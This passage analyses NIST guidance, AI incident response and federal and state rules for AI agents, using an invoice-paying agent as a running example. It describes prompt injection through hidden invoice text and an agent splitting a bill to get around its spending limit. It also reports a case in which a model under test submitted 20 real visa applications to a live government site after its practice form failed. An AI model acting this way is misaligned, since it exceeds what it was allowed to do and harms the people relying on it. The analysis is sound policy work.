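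Both pieces of advice appear only under Defend, the column for security tools. Under Secure, which covers the company with the invoice agent, NIST applies standard practices to risk responses, at priority 3. Listing an agent's permissions and suspending its autonomy are just as useful for an agent that pays bills, so NIST could move both to the column of general considerations. The priorities for GV.RR-02 look odd for the same reason. Deciding who is accountable for an autonomous system is a high priority when the system blocks network traffic but only foundational when it does other work, even if that work is harder to undo.

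### Outcomes and controls

The subcategories are outcomes, and they leave an organisation more choice about what to do than the controls in an SP 800-53 overlay. Under ID.AM-03, an organisation maintains a representation of its authorised network traffic and data flows. The company could meet this outcome with a good diagram showing that text from a stranger's email can reach the payment service. Megas and colleagues list six SP 800-53 controls next to the outcome, including AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement. To satisfy AC-4, the company has to make its systems enforce rules about where information may go, which would give it a reason to close the dangerous route that the diagram helped it find.

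Managers can use outcomes to set priorities and to explain their plans to a board or a supplier, but engineers and assessors need the controls. The draft's links between outcomes and controls are weak because they come unchanged from NIST's general mapping between the Framework and the catalogue, so the controls were not selected with AI in mind. For GV.PO-01, on security policy, the draft lists the first control in each of 20 families, which is little help to someone writing a policy on agents. Megas and colleagues refer readers to the planned overlays for advice on implementation.

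### Comments and status

NIST discussed the draft at a workshop on January 14, 2026 and took comments on it until January 30. According to NIST's summary, the main themes of the workshop included governance, the Profile's stability over time, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, the need for a consistent AI taxonomy, and requests for specific, risk-based guidance with use cases.

The request for a taxonomy is well founded. Megas and colleagues deliberately don't define AI, to keep the Profile from becoming outdated, and they left the glossary for a later draft. They use "agents", "agentic systems" and "autonomous systems" without distinguishing them, so two companies could reasonably disagree about which entries apply to the same product. Use cases would also help, since working through all six functions for a single agent would have exposed the misplaced advice on autonomy.

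The Profile (IR 8596) was still a draft in August 2026, according to NIST's page for *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026). The next version should be the initial public draft, and Megas and colleagues warned that significant changes were possible before the final version.

### What counts as an AI incident?

NIST's main guide for organisations that have already been attacked is SP 800-61, on incident response. The current version, Revision 3, is dated April 3, 2025, according to NIST's *Incident Response* page. Like the Cyber AI Profile, it is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces the guide back to a 1991 NIST publication and says its readers are every organisation's incident response team. The guide covers cybersecurity incidents,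 but agents can also cause problems that don't look like cybersecurity incidents.

A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 illustrates the difficulty. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. An ordinary response team would have found no intruder, stolen password or malware to deal with.

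The White House AI Action Plan had already directed NIST to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incident management with more than 400 participants, and it published the workshop report, IR 8621, on November 2. According to NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report presents what participants said about current practice, gaps and responsibilities. It covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions, but it is not guidance.

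Two NIST staff members had proposed that division at the start of the workshop. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, distinguish:

- **AI cybersecurity incidents**, in which someone without lawful authority endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on them. Their examples include prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft.
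- **AI-induced incidents**, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm without such a compromise. These range from a criminal who uses a model to help build a weapon to hallucinations and specification gaming.

The false invoice with hidden text is an AI cybersecurity incident. The agent splitting a $9,000 bill to get around its limit is an AI-induced incident. The visa applications are harder to classify. They came from a malfunction, but the working definition requires harm, and it is debatable whether 20 forms that nobody processed caused any. Requiring harm excludes near misses, which offer lessons without the damage.

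The scheme also depends on the cause, which is often unknown when the response has to begin. Suppose the company discovers a $4,900 payment to an unfamiliar account. The agent may have obeyed hidden text or misread a digit, or the supplier may have changed banks. In each case, the company should first call the bank, route further payments through a clerk and save the email. A plan that starts from the effect would let the company act before it knows the cause.

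Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, told the workshop that 95% of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021 were unintentional. The analysis came from In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The share for agents could be quite different, because most of those systems had little in common with today's agents and press reports miss attacks that victims never noticed or kept quiet. It would still be unwise to plan only for attackers.

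### Which evidence should a company keep?

NIST's bulletin on IR 8621 lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. The following is therefore an illustration of what an investigator of the $4,900 payment would need beyond the event logs that AU-2 already calls for.

The agent's memory is the evidence most easily lost. If the agent relied on a false note it saved weeks earlier, the email that came with the latest invoice contains nothing suspicious, so the investigator needs a copy of the notes as they were before the payment, with the date and origin of each. Restarting the agent, many people's first reaction to a fault, may also destroy the text it was working on. The company should copy the notes and this text before it changes anything. Some evidence is outside the company's control, because the model provider may have replaced the model version or, under its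 contract, stored nothing.

Preserved evidence can also be dangerous, because the saved email still contains the attacker's hidden instructions. Megas and colleagues suggest that AI could organise evidence and draft incident summaries for people to review. An assistant that reads the email to write a summary could obey the instructions too, so it should have no tools that can send messages or change records.

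Recovery also differs. After an ordinary break-in, a company removes the malware, fixes the vulnerability and restores its files from a clean backup. Restoring the invoice agent brings back the same model, so the same email will probably work again. The company has to change something outside the model, such as the rule on new bank accounts, before letting the agent pay bills on its own.

### Who has to do what?

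The list of future work also includes clarifying how model developers, deployers and users share responsibility. Each sees a different part of an agent incident. A user may notice it first, such as a clerk whose supplier complains about an unpaid bill. The company that deploys the agent can stop it and has the email. Only the developer can check whether the email's wording works on its other customers' agents, and change the model.

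They need each other's information but have good reasons not to share it. The developer can't reproduce the failure without the email, but the email contains the supplier's prices and bank details. The Cyber AI Profile recommends including suppliers in incident planning (GV.SC-08) and, for security tools, requiring vendors to support customers during incidents (GV.SC-05). Whether a supplier must report an incident usually depends on its contract.

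NIST's presentation at the workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments to help them all learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. The company could remove the supplier's details and share the wording of the false invoice with other firms the same afternoon, even if the $4,900 incident did not qualify for a report to any authority.

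So far, the government has concentrated on the developers of leading models. Hoefer reports that after Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. That month, NIST, NSA and CISA published key practices on incidents, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices are voluntary, and deployers of such agents may also use them.

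*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this focus is too narrow. It points out that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations. It also cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. This matters for the division of duties because a company that runs its invoice agent on a downloaded model may have no developer to call, and would then have to do the developer's share of the work itself or leave it undone.

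### The planned update of SP 800-61

NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and to explore new resources for model developers, but the November bulletin gives no dates. Raunak and Cihon described two workstreams in May, one to update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI and the other to write recommendations on misuse and malfunction.

Nelson asked which actual incidents call for new guidance, and NIST has to settle that for the update. AI can be the target of an attack, or it can be used to deceive people or to strengthen attackers or defenders, but only attacks on AI fit the working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. If an attacker's agent writes 500 tailored invoices and a human clerk pays one, the victim hasn't used AI. Revision 3 doesn't presume that defenders use AI, and its existing advice may serve that victim well enough. The case for new text is strongest where the victim's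 own agent made the payment, because of the problems with memory, evidence and recovery.

The work on malfunctions may help ordinary companies less, because Raunak and Cihon would focus it on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". An agent that splits a supplier's bill, for example, threatens neither. Such companies may have to adapt their own plans in the meantime, and Hengesbaugh (2026) says in *Thought for the week* that few organisations have done so. He recommends starting with an incident response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

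## When does NIST guidance bind federal agencies and their suppliers?

A company can use as much or as little of NIST's incident guide as it likes. A federal agency has much less freedom with SP 800-53. NIST wrote that as guidance too, but other parts of the government have made its baselines compulsory. Similarly, a supplier of an invoice agent doesn't have to follow any NIST document until it sells the agent to a buyer whose statute, policy or contract refers to one.

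### The law behind the baselines

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of the agency's information, including information on systems that a contractor runs for the agency. Agency heads must comply with the standards that the Secretary of Commerce issues based on NIST's work, and a related provision lets the Secretary make those standards "compulsory and binding".

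FIPS 200, a standard published in March 2006, connects the statute to the control catalogue. It sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, such as access control and staff training, and an agency meets them by applying the SP 800-53 baseline for the system's impact level. The agency can tailor the baseline and record its reasons, but cannot waive the standard. These rules do not cover national security systems, which have their own.

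Only the controls in the baselines are mandatory, not the whole catalogue. AU-10 (Non-repudiation) and AC-25 (Reference Monitor) would both help with agents, but an office with a moderate-impact system doesn't have to adopt either, because neither is in the moderate baseline. To require every such office to limit an agent's total payments, NIST would have to add the limit to that baseline. Adding it to an overlay, or to the catalogue as a new enhancement, would make it available but not mandatory.

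In its 2016 Circular A-130, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) expects agencies to follow NIST's guidelines as well as its standards, generally within a year of publication. On a broad reading, this could make the AI overlays compulsory for agencies once NIST finishes them. But agencies have discretion in how they apply guidelines, and NIST has stressed that the overlays are voluntary, so an agency that declined to use them would have a good defence.

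Each agency's inspector general evaluates its security every year, and OMB reports the results to Congress. FISMA contains no fines, so an agency that neglects its baseline risks a bad report and questions about its budget. These consequences are much weaker than those its suppliers face.

### Authorization to operate and FedRAMP

Before an agency starts using a system, a senior official must formally accept the risk of running it by granting an authorization to operate. The official reads the system's security plan, an assessor's report and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them.

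The official has wide discretion. They could accept an invoice agent that fails AC-6, Least Privilege, on condition that a clerk confirms every payment. They could also refuse an agent that meets the moderate baseline because it paid too many forged invoices in a test. The official could therefore apply the Generative AI Profile, or an agent overlay, without waiting for OMB or Congress. But two agencies may treat the same product quite differently, which is a drawback for suppliers.

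FedRAMP reduces this duplication for cloud services. OMB started it in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The provider normally pays an accredited outside firm to assess its service against FedRAMP's version of the SP 800-53 baselines. At the moderate level, that version has 323 controls and enhancements, compared with 287 in NIST's own baseline. Other agencies should then presume the assessment is adequate, but each still decides for itself whether to authorise the service.

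The SP 800-53 baselines are binding in practice for cloud suppliers, although no law requires a software company to apply them to its cloud service. A company that refuses has very little chance of selling the service to an agency that wants to put federal information on it. Suppliers do have some choice of method. In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a second route, called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on long written descriptions of each control.

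FedRAMP was not designed for agents. An assessor would check the invoice agent's accounts, logs and network connections. FedRAMP also adds penetration testing to the moderate baseline, so a tester could send the agent forged invoices with hidden text. But the control doesn't mention prompt injection, so a tester could also satisfy it by attacking only the login page.

### OMB's terms for using and buying AI

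OMB also issued two memoranda on April 3, 2025, that tell agencies how to use AI (M-25-21) and how to buy it (M-25-22). When the White House (2025) announced them, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI on unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement. In late June 2026, both memoranda were still on OMB's list of its policies.

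M-25-21 reserves its strictest rules for high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight, or stop using them. An agent that decided claims for disability benefits would be high-impact, but one that pays matched bills probably isn't. The classification depends on the decision's effect on people, so an agent can control a lot of money without being high-impact.

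M-25-22 covers contract terms a buyer would want, such as data ownership and the ability to change suppliers. It also suggests that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features, which would help an office whose accounting software gains an agent.

The next AI memorandum, M-26-04, came on December 11, 2025. As Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, explains, it carries out an executive order against "woke" AI, which requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought, OMB's director, requires agencies to ask vendors for at least four things:

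- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model
- resources that help users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

The same duty applies when a vendor builds a language model into other software, so it covers the invoice agent.

The memorandum doesn't mention NIST, and it refers to red-teaming only as a way to find bias. An agency could follow it closely, learn how a model answers political questions, and still not know whether an email can hijack the model. A good system card may cover hijacking, but the vendor decides what the card includes.

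Under M-26-04, agencies should state in the contract which requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against cheating the government, because a false statement must be material to create liability. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

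### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for much of the government. Agencies can order directly from its Schedules, which are long-term contracts with agreed terms. On March 6, 2026, GSA proposed an AI clause for the Schedules. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called it a big deal for contractors and potentially their subcontractors. Under the draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers "must insert" the clause in contracts for AI capabilities.

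GSA's revised draft of June 17 narrowed the clause to large language models and divided suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). GSA defined these roles by the categories of "AI actors" in Appendix A of NIST's AI RMF. The draft would not have required suppliers to perform the framework's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), but the categories in this voluntary framework would have determined which contractual duties each supplier had.

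Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the June draft of GSA's AI clause, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a policy that its contracting staff follow in place of the published regulation. It took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to the Schedules on November 6.

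The final clause expressly covers an "agentic system", according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA deleted the four role definitions, but contractors must still pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data and do "AI design, AI development, AI deployment, or operation and monitoring tasks". Those are the names of the first four categories in the AI RMF's appendix. The clause also uses SP 800-53's definition of open-source software.

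*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists several contract terms that would matter to the buyer of an agent. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that significantly weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or worsens its performance. The government can suspend the model at any time. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value.

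The seven-day notice gives a small buyer a term it could rarely negotiate alone, but the notice comes after the change, so the office can't repeat its injection tests beforehand. According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft also required 30 days' notice before planned material changes.

The clause mainly protects government data, though, so a hijacked agent that sends money to a thief without revealing any information may not violate it.

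### How SP 800-171 became a condition of defence work

The best evidence on how NIST guidance becomes compulsory for suppliers comes from an older document, SP 800-171. It covers controlled unclassified information on contractors' own computers. This is sensitive but not secret information, such as technical drawings of a weapon part. NIST derived the document's requirements, 110 of them in the version the Pentagon uses, from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53.

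| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 |
| August 2015 | The Defense Department writes it into a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 |
| December 31, 2017 | Contractors reach the deadline for implementing it |
| July 2019 | The department's inspector general reports inconsistent compliance |
| November 30, 2020 | Contractors must score their own compliance and file the result before winning certain contracts |
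| December 16, 2024 | The rule establishing the certification programme takes effect |
| November 10, 2025 | Certification requirements start to appear in new contracts |
| November 10, 2026 | Scheduled start of the phase in which many contracts require an outside assessment |

The guidance became a contractual duty within about two months, but the government took more than ten years to build a system for checking compliance. For the first five years, it mostly took contractors at their word. The inspector general's staff visited contractors and found basic failures, such as weak passwords and logins without a second factor.

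Self-scoring improved the records, but companies did not always report their scores honestly. A company that meets all 110 requirements scores 110, and each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, so the lowest possible score is −203. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated a score of −142. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million.

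The government pursued MORSECORP under the False Claims Act, which allows it to recover up to three times its losses plus penalties. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The government doesn't have to show that anyone stole data, only that the company knowingly made a false claim that mattered to payment. Other settlements over contractors' cybersecurity include:

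- Aerojet Rocketdyne, $9 million in July 2022, in a case brought by its former head of cybersecurity
- Pennsylvania State University, $1.25 million in October 2024
- Raytheon and Nightwing, $8.4 million in May 2025
- a Georgia Tech research corporation, $875,000 in September 2025

Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted security terms without investing enough to understand and meet them. The settlements show how much a company can pay for a false promise, though they don't establish that every allegation was true. Firms that prepared early gained a competitive advantage.

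The certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), has three levels. Level 1 covers basic safeguards, Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds requirements against the most skilled attackers. Some Level 2 contractors may assess themselves, while others need an accredited outside assessor every three years. The department estimated that an outside assessment and its yearly confirmations would cost a small company about $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. Self-assessment would cost a small company about $37,000.

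Those figures exclude the cost of meeting the requirements, because the department reasoned that contractors should have been meeting them since 2017. A small firm that has never met them must pay for both compliance and the assessment. If its defence contract is worth $50,000 a year, the outside assessment alone would cost about 70% of the contract's revenue over three years.

SP 800-171 also shows that contracts can require an older edition of NIST guidance than the current one. NIST published a third revision in May 2024, but the Defense Department had already told contractors to keep using the second, so that their duties would not change as soon as a new edition came out. If an agency wrote a NIST agent overlay into its contracts, suppliers could likewise be complying with an old edition after attackers had changed their methods. The department replaced other parts of its rules in 2026,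 and its *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) directs contracting officers to revised provisions on information and supply chain security.

### A defence framework for AI

Congress ordered something similar for AI in Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. The department must develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. As Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains, it must then put the framework into its acquisition rules and CMMC, so that it binds contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the military.

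Congress seems to have considered the complaints about CMMC's cost. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) notes that the Department of Defense must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the security requirements. An agent that books meeting rooms should therefore face lighter requirements than one that orders ammunition.

Two neighbouring provisions could supply some of the content. Section 1512 required a review of how the department secures AI, including gaps in current practice and commercial tools that protect AI while it runs. The report was due on August 31, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 1533 gives a team until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing AI models, which must include testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

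NIST's agent overlay would be an obvious source for the section 1513 framework, since CMMC already relies on SP 800-171. But NIST plans to release that overlay last in the series, and the department may not wait for it. If the department writes its own controls for agents first, suppliers could face a mandatory defence framework and a voluntary NIST one that use different terms for the same safeguards.

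### A requirement that OMB withdrew

NIST guidance can also stop being binding without any change to its text. In September 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers that they followed certain practices in SP 800-218, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. Wiley Rein's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes this statement as a self-attestation and reports that OMB has since rescinded the mandate.

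On January 23, 2026, OMB withdrew the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides for itself whether to use the attestation form or consult SP 800-218.

Steve Lipner, who heads SAFECode, the software industry's security group, disagreed about the burden. He wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his group's main concern had been that OMB required only some of NIST's practices, and that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet them anyway. His argument doesn't cover less mature companies, which would have found the requirement hardest to meet but were also the most likely to change because of it.

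Withdrawal also burdens suppliers. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* notes that the attestation form was one of the few security requirements common to contractors across all agencies. A supplier with 20 federal customers could now receive 20 different questionnaires. The baselines are harder to reverse because they rest on a statute and a mandatory standard, which a single memorandum cannot repeal.

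### Selling the invoice agent to an agency

Suppose a small vendor offers the invoice agent as a cloud service to a civilian office and rents the agent's language model from a larger developer.

1. The office rates the agent as a moderate-impact system, so the moderate baseline applies by law. The office may add AC-3(13), Attribute-based Access Control, to require that each payment match an order, but nothing obliges it to.
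2. The vendor seeks a FedRAMP authorization and hires an outside assessor. The assessment has to account for the rented model, because the text of every invoice passes through it.
3. In its request for offers, the office asks for the documents listed in M-26-04. The vendor gets most of them from the model developer.
4. If the office buys through a GSA Schedule, the contract contains the AI clause. The vendor now has to pass its terms to the model developer, or obtain a statement that the developer meets them.
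5. An official reviews the evidence and decides whether to authorise the system. This is the last opportunity before launch for the office to insist on forged-invoice tests or a daily limit on total payments.

A defence buyer might also require CMMC if the vendor kept sensitive unclassified information on its own office network. Contracts that cover only off-the-shelf products are exempt.

Once the agent is running, an older law may restrict it more than any NIST document does. For most civilian agencies, the Treasury sends the money after a certifying officer at the agency vouches for the payment. That officer can be personally liable if the payment is improper. An officer who let the agent prepare $4,900 payments unchecked would be risking their own money, so they have a strong reason to demand a rule on new bank accounts.

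Suppose the false invoice for $4,900 succeeds. The office met its baseline, the vendor kept its FedRAMP authorization, and no government data leaked. Quite possibly, neither broke a security requirement, because no compulsory document required anyone to check where the account number came from.

### Which of NIST's documents are binding in practice?

Guidance is de facto binding on a firm if no law requires the firm to follow it but the firm would lose business or legal protection by ignoring it. The table applies this test to sales to the federal government.

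| Document | Who requires it | Who checks | What refusal costs | Is an alternative acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 baselines | FISMA and FIPS 200, for agencies; FedRAMP, for cloud suppliers | Inspectors general, outside assessors and authorising officials | A bad audit for an agency; most federal sales for a cloud supplier | Yes, through tailoring and compensating controls |
| AI RMF | No general rule for suppliers; a particular contract may | Whoever wrote it into the contract | That contract, at most | Usually, unless the contract names only the AI RMF |
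| Generative AI Profile | No general rule for suppliers | Nobody by default | Usually nothing | Yes |
| Single-agent and multi-agent overlays | Nobody, since NIST has not published them | Nobody | Nothing | Not yet relevant |

The baselines are clearly de facto binding on cloud suppliers. The law binds agencies to them directly, but an agency can replace a control with another safeguard or accept the risk of doing without it. The baseline therefore mainly requires an agency to follow a process and record its reasons.

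The AI RMF and the Profile generally don't bind federal suppliers. GSA's clause uses some of the framework's vocabulary, but a contractor could comply without having read the rest of the framework. Federal buyers can still ask about the AI RMF in a questionnaire, and a vendor that wants the sale will probably answer. This commercial pressure varies by buyer, and a vendor can often satisfy it with a good answer based on another framework. Some state laws give the AI RMF more force, through legal defences rather than purchasing.

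The agent overlays will probably remain optional for some time after NIST publishes them. The fastest way to make some of their controls binding would be for FedRAMP to add them to its moderate baseline, because that would reach every new cloud supplier at once. The Pentagon could do the same for defence work through section 1513. In both cases, the controls would need firmer wording than NIST's sample entries for predictive AI before an assessor or a court could enforce them.

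### Should the government regulate agents through its purchases?

**Speed** is the most obvious advantage. GSA went from its March draft to an effective clause in less than eight months. Congress has passed no comparable law on agents, and ordinary rulemaking often takes years. But moving this quickly also caused a problem. According to Letson and colleagues, the March draft banned all AI components from outside the United States, which many AI products could hardly have avoided using, and GSA had to replace the ban with criteria in June.

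The government also has leverage that a private buyer lacks, because its vendors have to pass terms along to model developers that have no federal contract. The Business Software Alliance (BSA) disputed this in its *Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), arguing that contractors cannot make requirements "flow up" to the developers of the models they use. The small vendor in the example has little bargaining power because it is one of its model developer's thousands of customers. GSA's final clause eases the problem by accepting attestations and records of careful selection, but the vendor remains responsible if the developer refuses to cooperate.

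The government can also use its buying power for purposes other than safety. In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to remove a supplier's restrictions by demanding that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology after the dispute. Other companies may conclude that they could lose far more than one contract by refusing a federal term.

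The third argument is that procurement can bring real assessment. The history of SP 800-171 supports this, since visits and outside reviews exposed failures that contractors had not reported. But an assessor finds only what the requirements cover. CAISI's hijacking tests showed that an agent that resists most known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, and an assessor with a list of 110 general safeguards would not discover that weakness. Vought's complaint that compliance crowds out security has some merit here, but it would be better to require tests of the agent's behaviour, and limits that an assessor can verify, than to drop assessment.

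Small firms have the most reason to object to the cost. A large contractor can spread a $118,000 assessment over hundreds of contracts, but a start-up may have only one. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance duties. BSA wanted GSA to recognise existing FedRAMP authorizations so that suppliers would not have to prove the same things twice. This is the most practical of these proposals because it would save money without weakening any safeguard. Inheriting controls from a cloud provider would also reduce a small vendor's costs.

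The cost argument is weaker for some agents than for others. A hijacked invoice agent could make many small payments that add up to losses of several times the price of a CMMC assessment, while the same assessment would be a waste for an agent that only drafts meeting notes. This favours requirements that depend on what an agent can do. Section 1513 allows such requirements, but GSA's clause mostly does not.

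The most serious objection concerns legitimacy. The general federal rulemaking law exempts public contract matters. A separate procurement statute requires agencies to publish significant purchasing policies for comment, with exceptions for urgent cases. A class deviation is even faster. GSA (2026) instructs its purchasing staff to follow deviation texts instead of the codified rules. Suppliers can decline, but Bradley (2026) expected Schedule holders to have 60 days to accept the AI clause or risk losing their contracts.

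GSA can reasonably reply that it published two drafts, held a listening session and received more than 75 comments in the summer. Its notice of the June draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), said that a deviation might come next. GSA also changed the text substantially. For example, the final clause contains a test very similar to one that Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University had proposed for deciding which information about the government's use of AI deserves protection. GSA has promised formal rulemaking but given no date, and until then suppliers have to comply with a text that has not been through it.

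Some problems remained after the comments. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Nobody has defined the phrase, so officials could use it against a vendor whose model they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version was much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but that an official could still pressure a vendor.

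An official cannot easily give a political meaning to a rule that an agent may pay out no more than $20,000 a day without approval, and the vendor can check in advance whether it complies. Procurement rules for agents work best when they impose duties of this kind, such as spending limits, protected logs and advance notice of model changes. NIST could supply the wording, and GSA or FedRAMP could adopt it without copying an entire overlay into every contract.

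## How does NIST guidance reach firms that do not sell to the government?

A company with no government customers can ignore FedRAMP and the GSA clause. It may still come across NIST's documents in a state statute, a customer's questionnaire, an insurance application or a lawsuit.

### The Texas defence

Texas has the most direct link between NIST and private firms through its 2025 AI act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, the act covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys AI there. The prohibitions and penalties are in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), chapter 552 of the state's business code.

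Under section 552.105, a company that the state sues is not liable if it discovered its violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile. The company can rely on another "nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" for AI instead of the profile.

The company needs no framework if it discovered the violation through feedback, through testing such as red-teaming, or by following a state agency's guidelines. Suppose a manager tells a recruitment agent to reject every applicant over 50. The act prohibits deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and it lists age among the protected characteristics. The company needs the Profile or a similar framework for its defence if the personnel department finds the instruction while reviewing the agent's settings, but not if the department finds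 the problem by sending the agent test applications.

The clause doesn't expressly require the company to correct the violation, but a separate provision gives it a good reason to. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company fixes the problem in that time and documents how. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

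### Does the defence protect a company whose agent causes harm?

In most cases the act wouldn't apply, because its main prohibitions on private companies require intent, for example to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate. A company does not violate these prohibitions if its agent pays a thief by mistake.

The Texas defence also applies only to claims brought by the state. The act doesn't let private parties sue, so a supplier whose confidential prices leaked through the invoice agent would have to sue under contract or negligence law.

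In the recruitment case, the act does apply, and the company would have to show substantial compliance. The act doesn't define that term, and the Profile sets no required minimum, so a court would have to rely mostly on the company's records of which actions it chose and why. Those records would also help in an investigation, because the attorney general can ask for a system's performance measures, known limitations and safeguards.

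A company could pass this test with a poorly restricted agent. The Profile has no action on limiting an agent's tools, so the company could let its recruitment agent send rejection letters without human review and still have its defence. A company that follows stricter advice written for agents has less legal certainty. A court might not consider the Berkeley profile "nationally recognized", and it might regard a future SP 800-53 overlay as a set of controls rather than a risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is legally safer but, like the Profile, isn't specific to agents. For now, a cautious company would follow the Profile for the defence and add its own limits on the agent for safety.

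Because the Texas act refers to the "most recent version," NIST can change what a company has to show there without a vote by the state's legislature. The act has no transition period, so a company's review under the 2024 edition could be out of date a week after it was finished if NIST replaced that edition, though the word "substantially" gives a court some room to be lenient.

The effect in Texas would depend on how NIST made the change. If it added actions on tool permissions to the Generative AI Profile, they would apply to the defence immediately. If it published a separate profile for agents, companies could keep their defence without following it, because it would be a new document rather than a new version of the existing one. Even a change of title could cause a dispute, because the act identifies the Profile by a name that includes "Artificial Intelligence", which NIST now writes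 as "Super Intelligence". A court would probably accept a retitled edition as the same document.

### Colorado's repeal and other state laws

Colorado's 2024 AI law relied on NIST more heavily. It required companies to use reasonable care when AI helped make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Companies could demonstrate this care by maintaining a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains. The bill also provided an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. In the version summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), this defence was available to companies that followed a recognised risk management framework.

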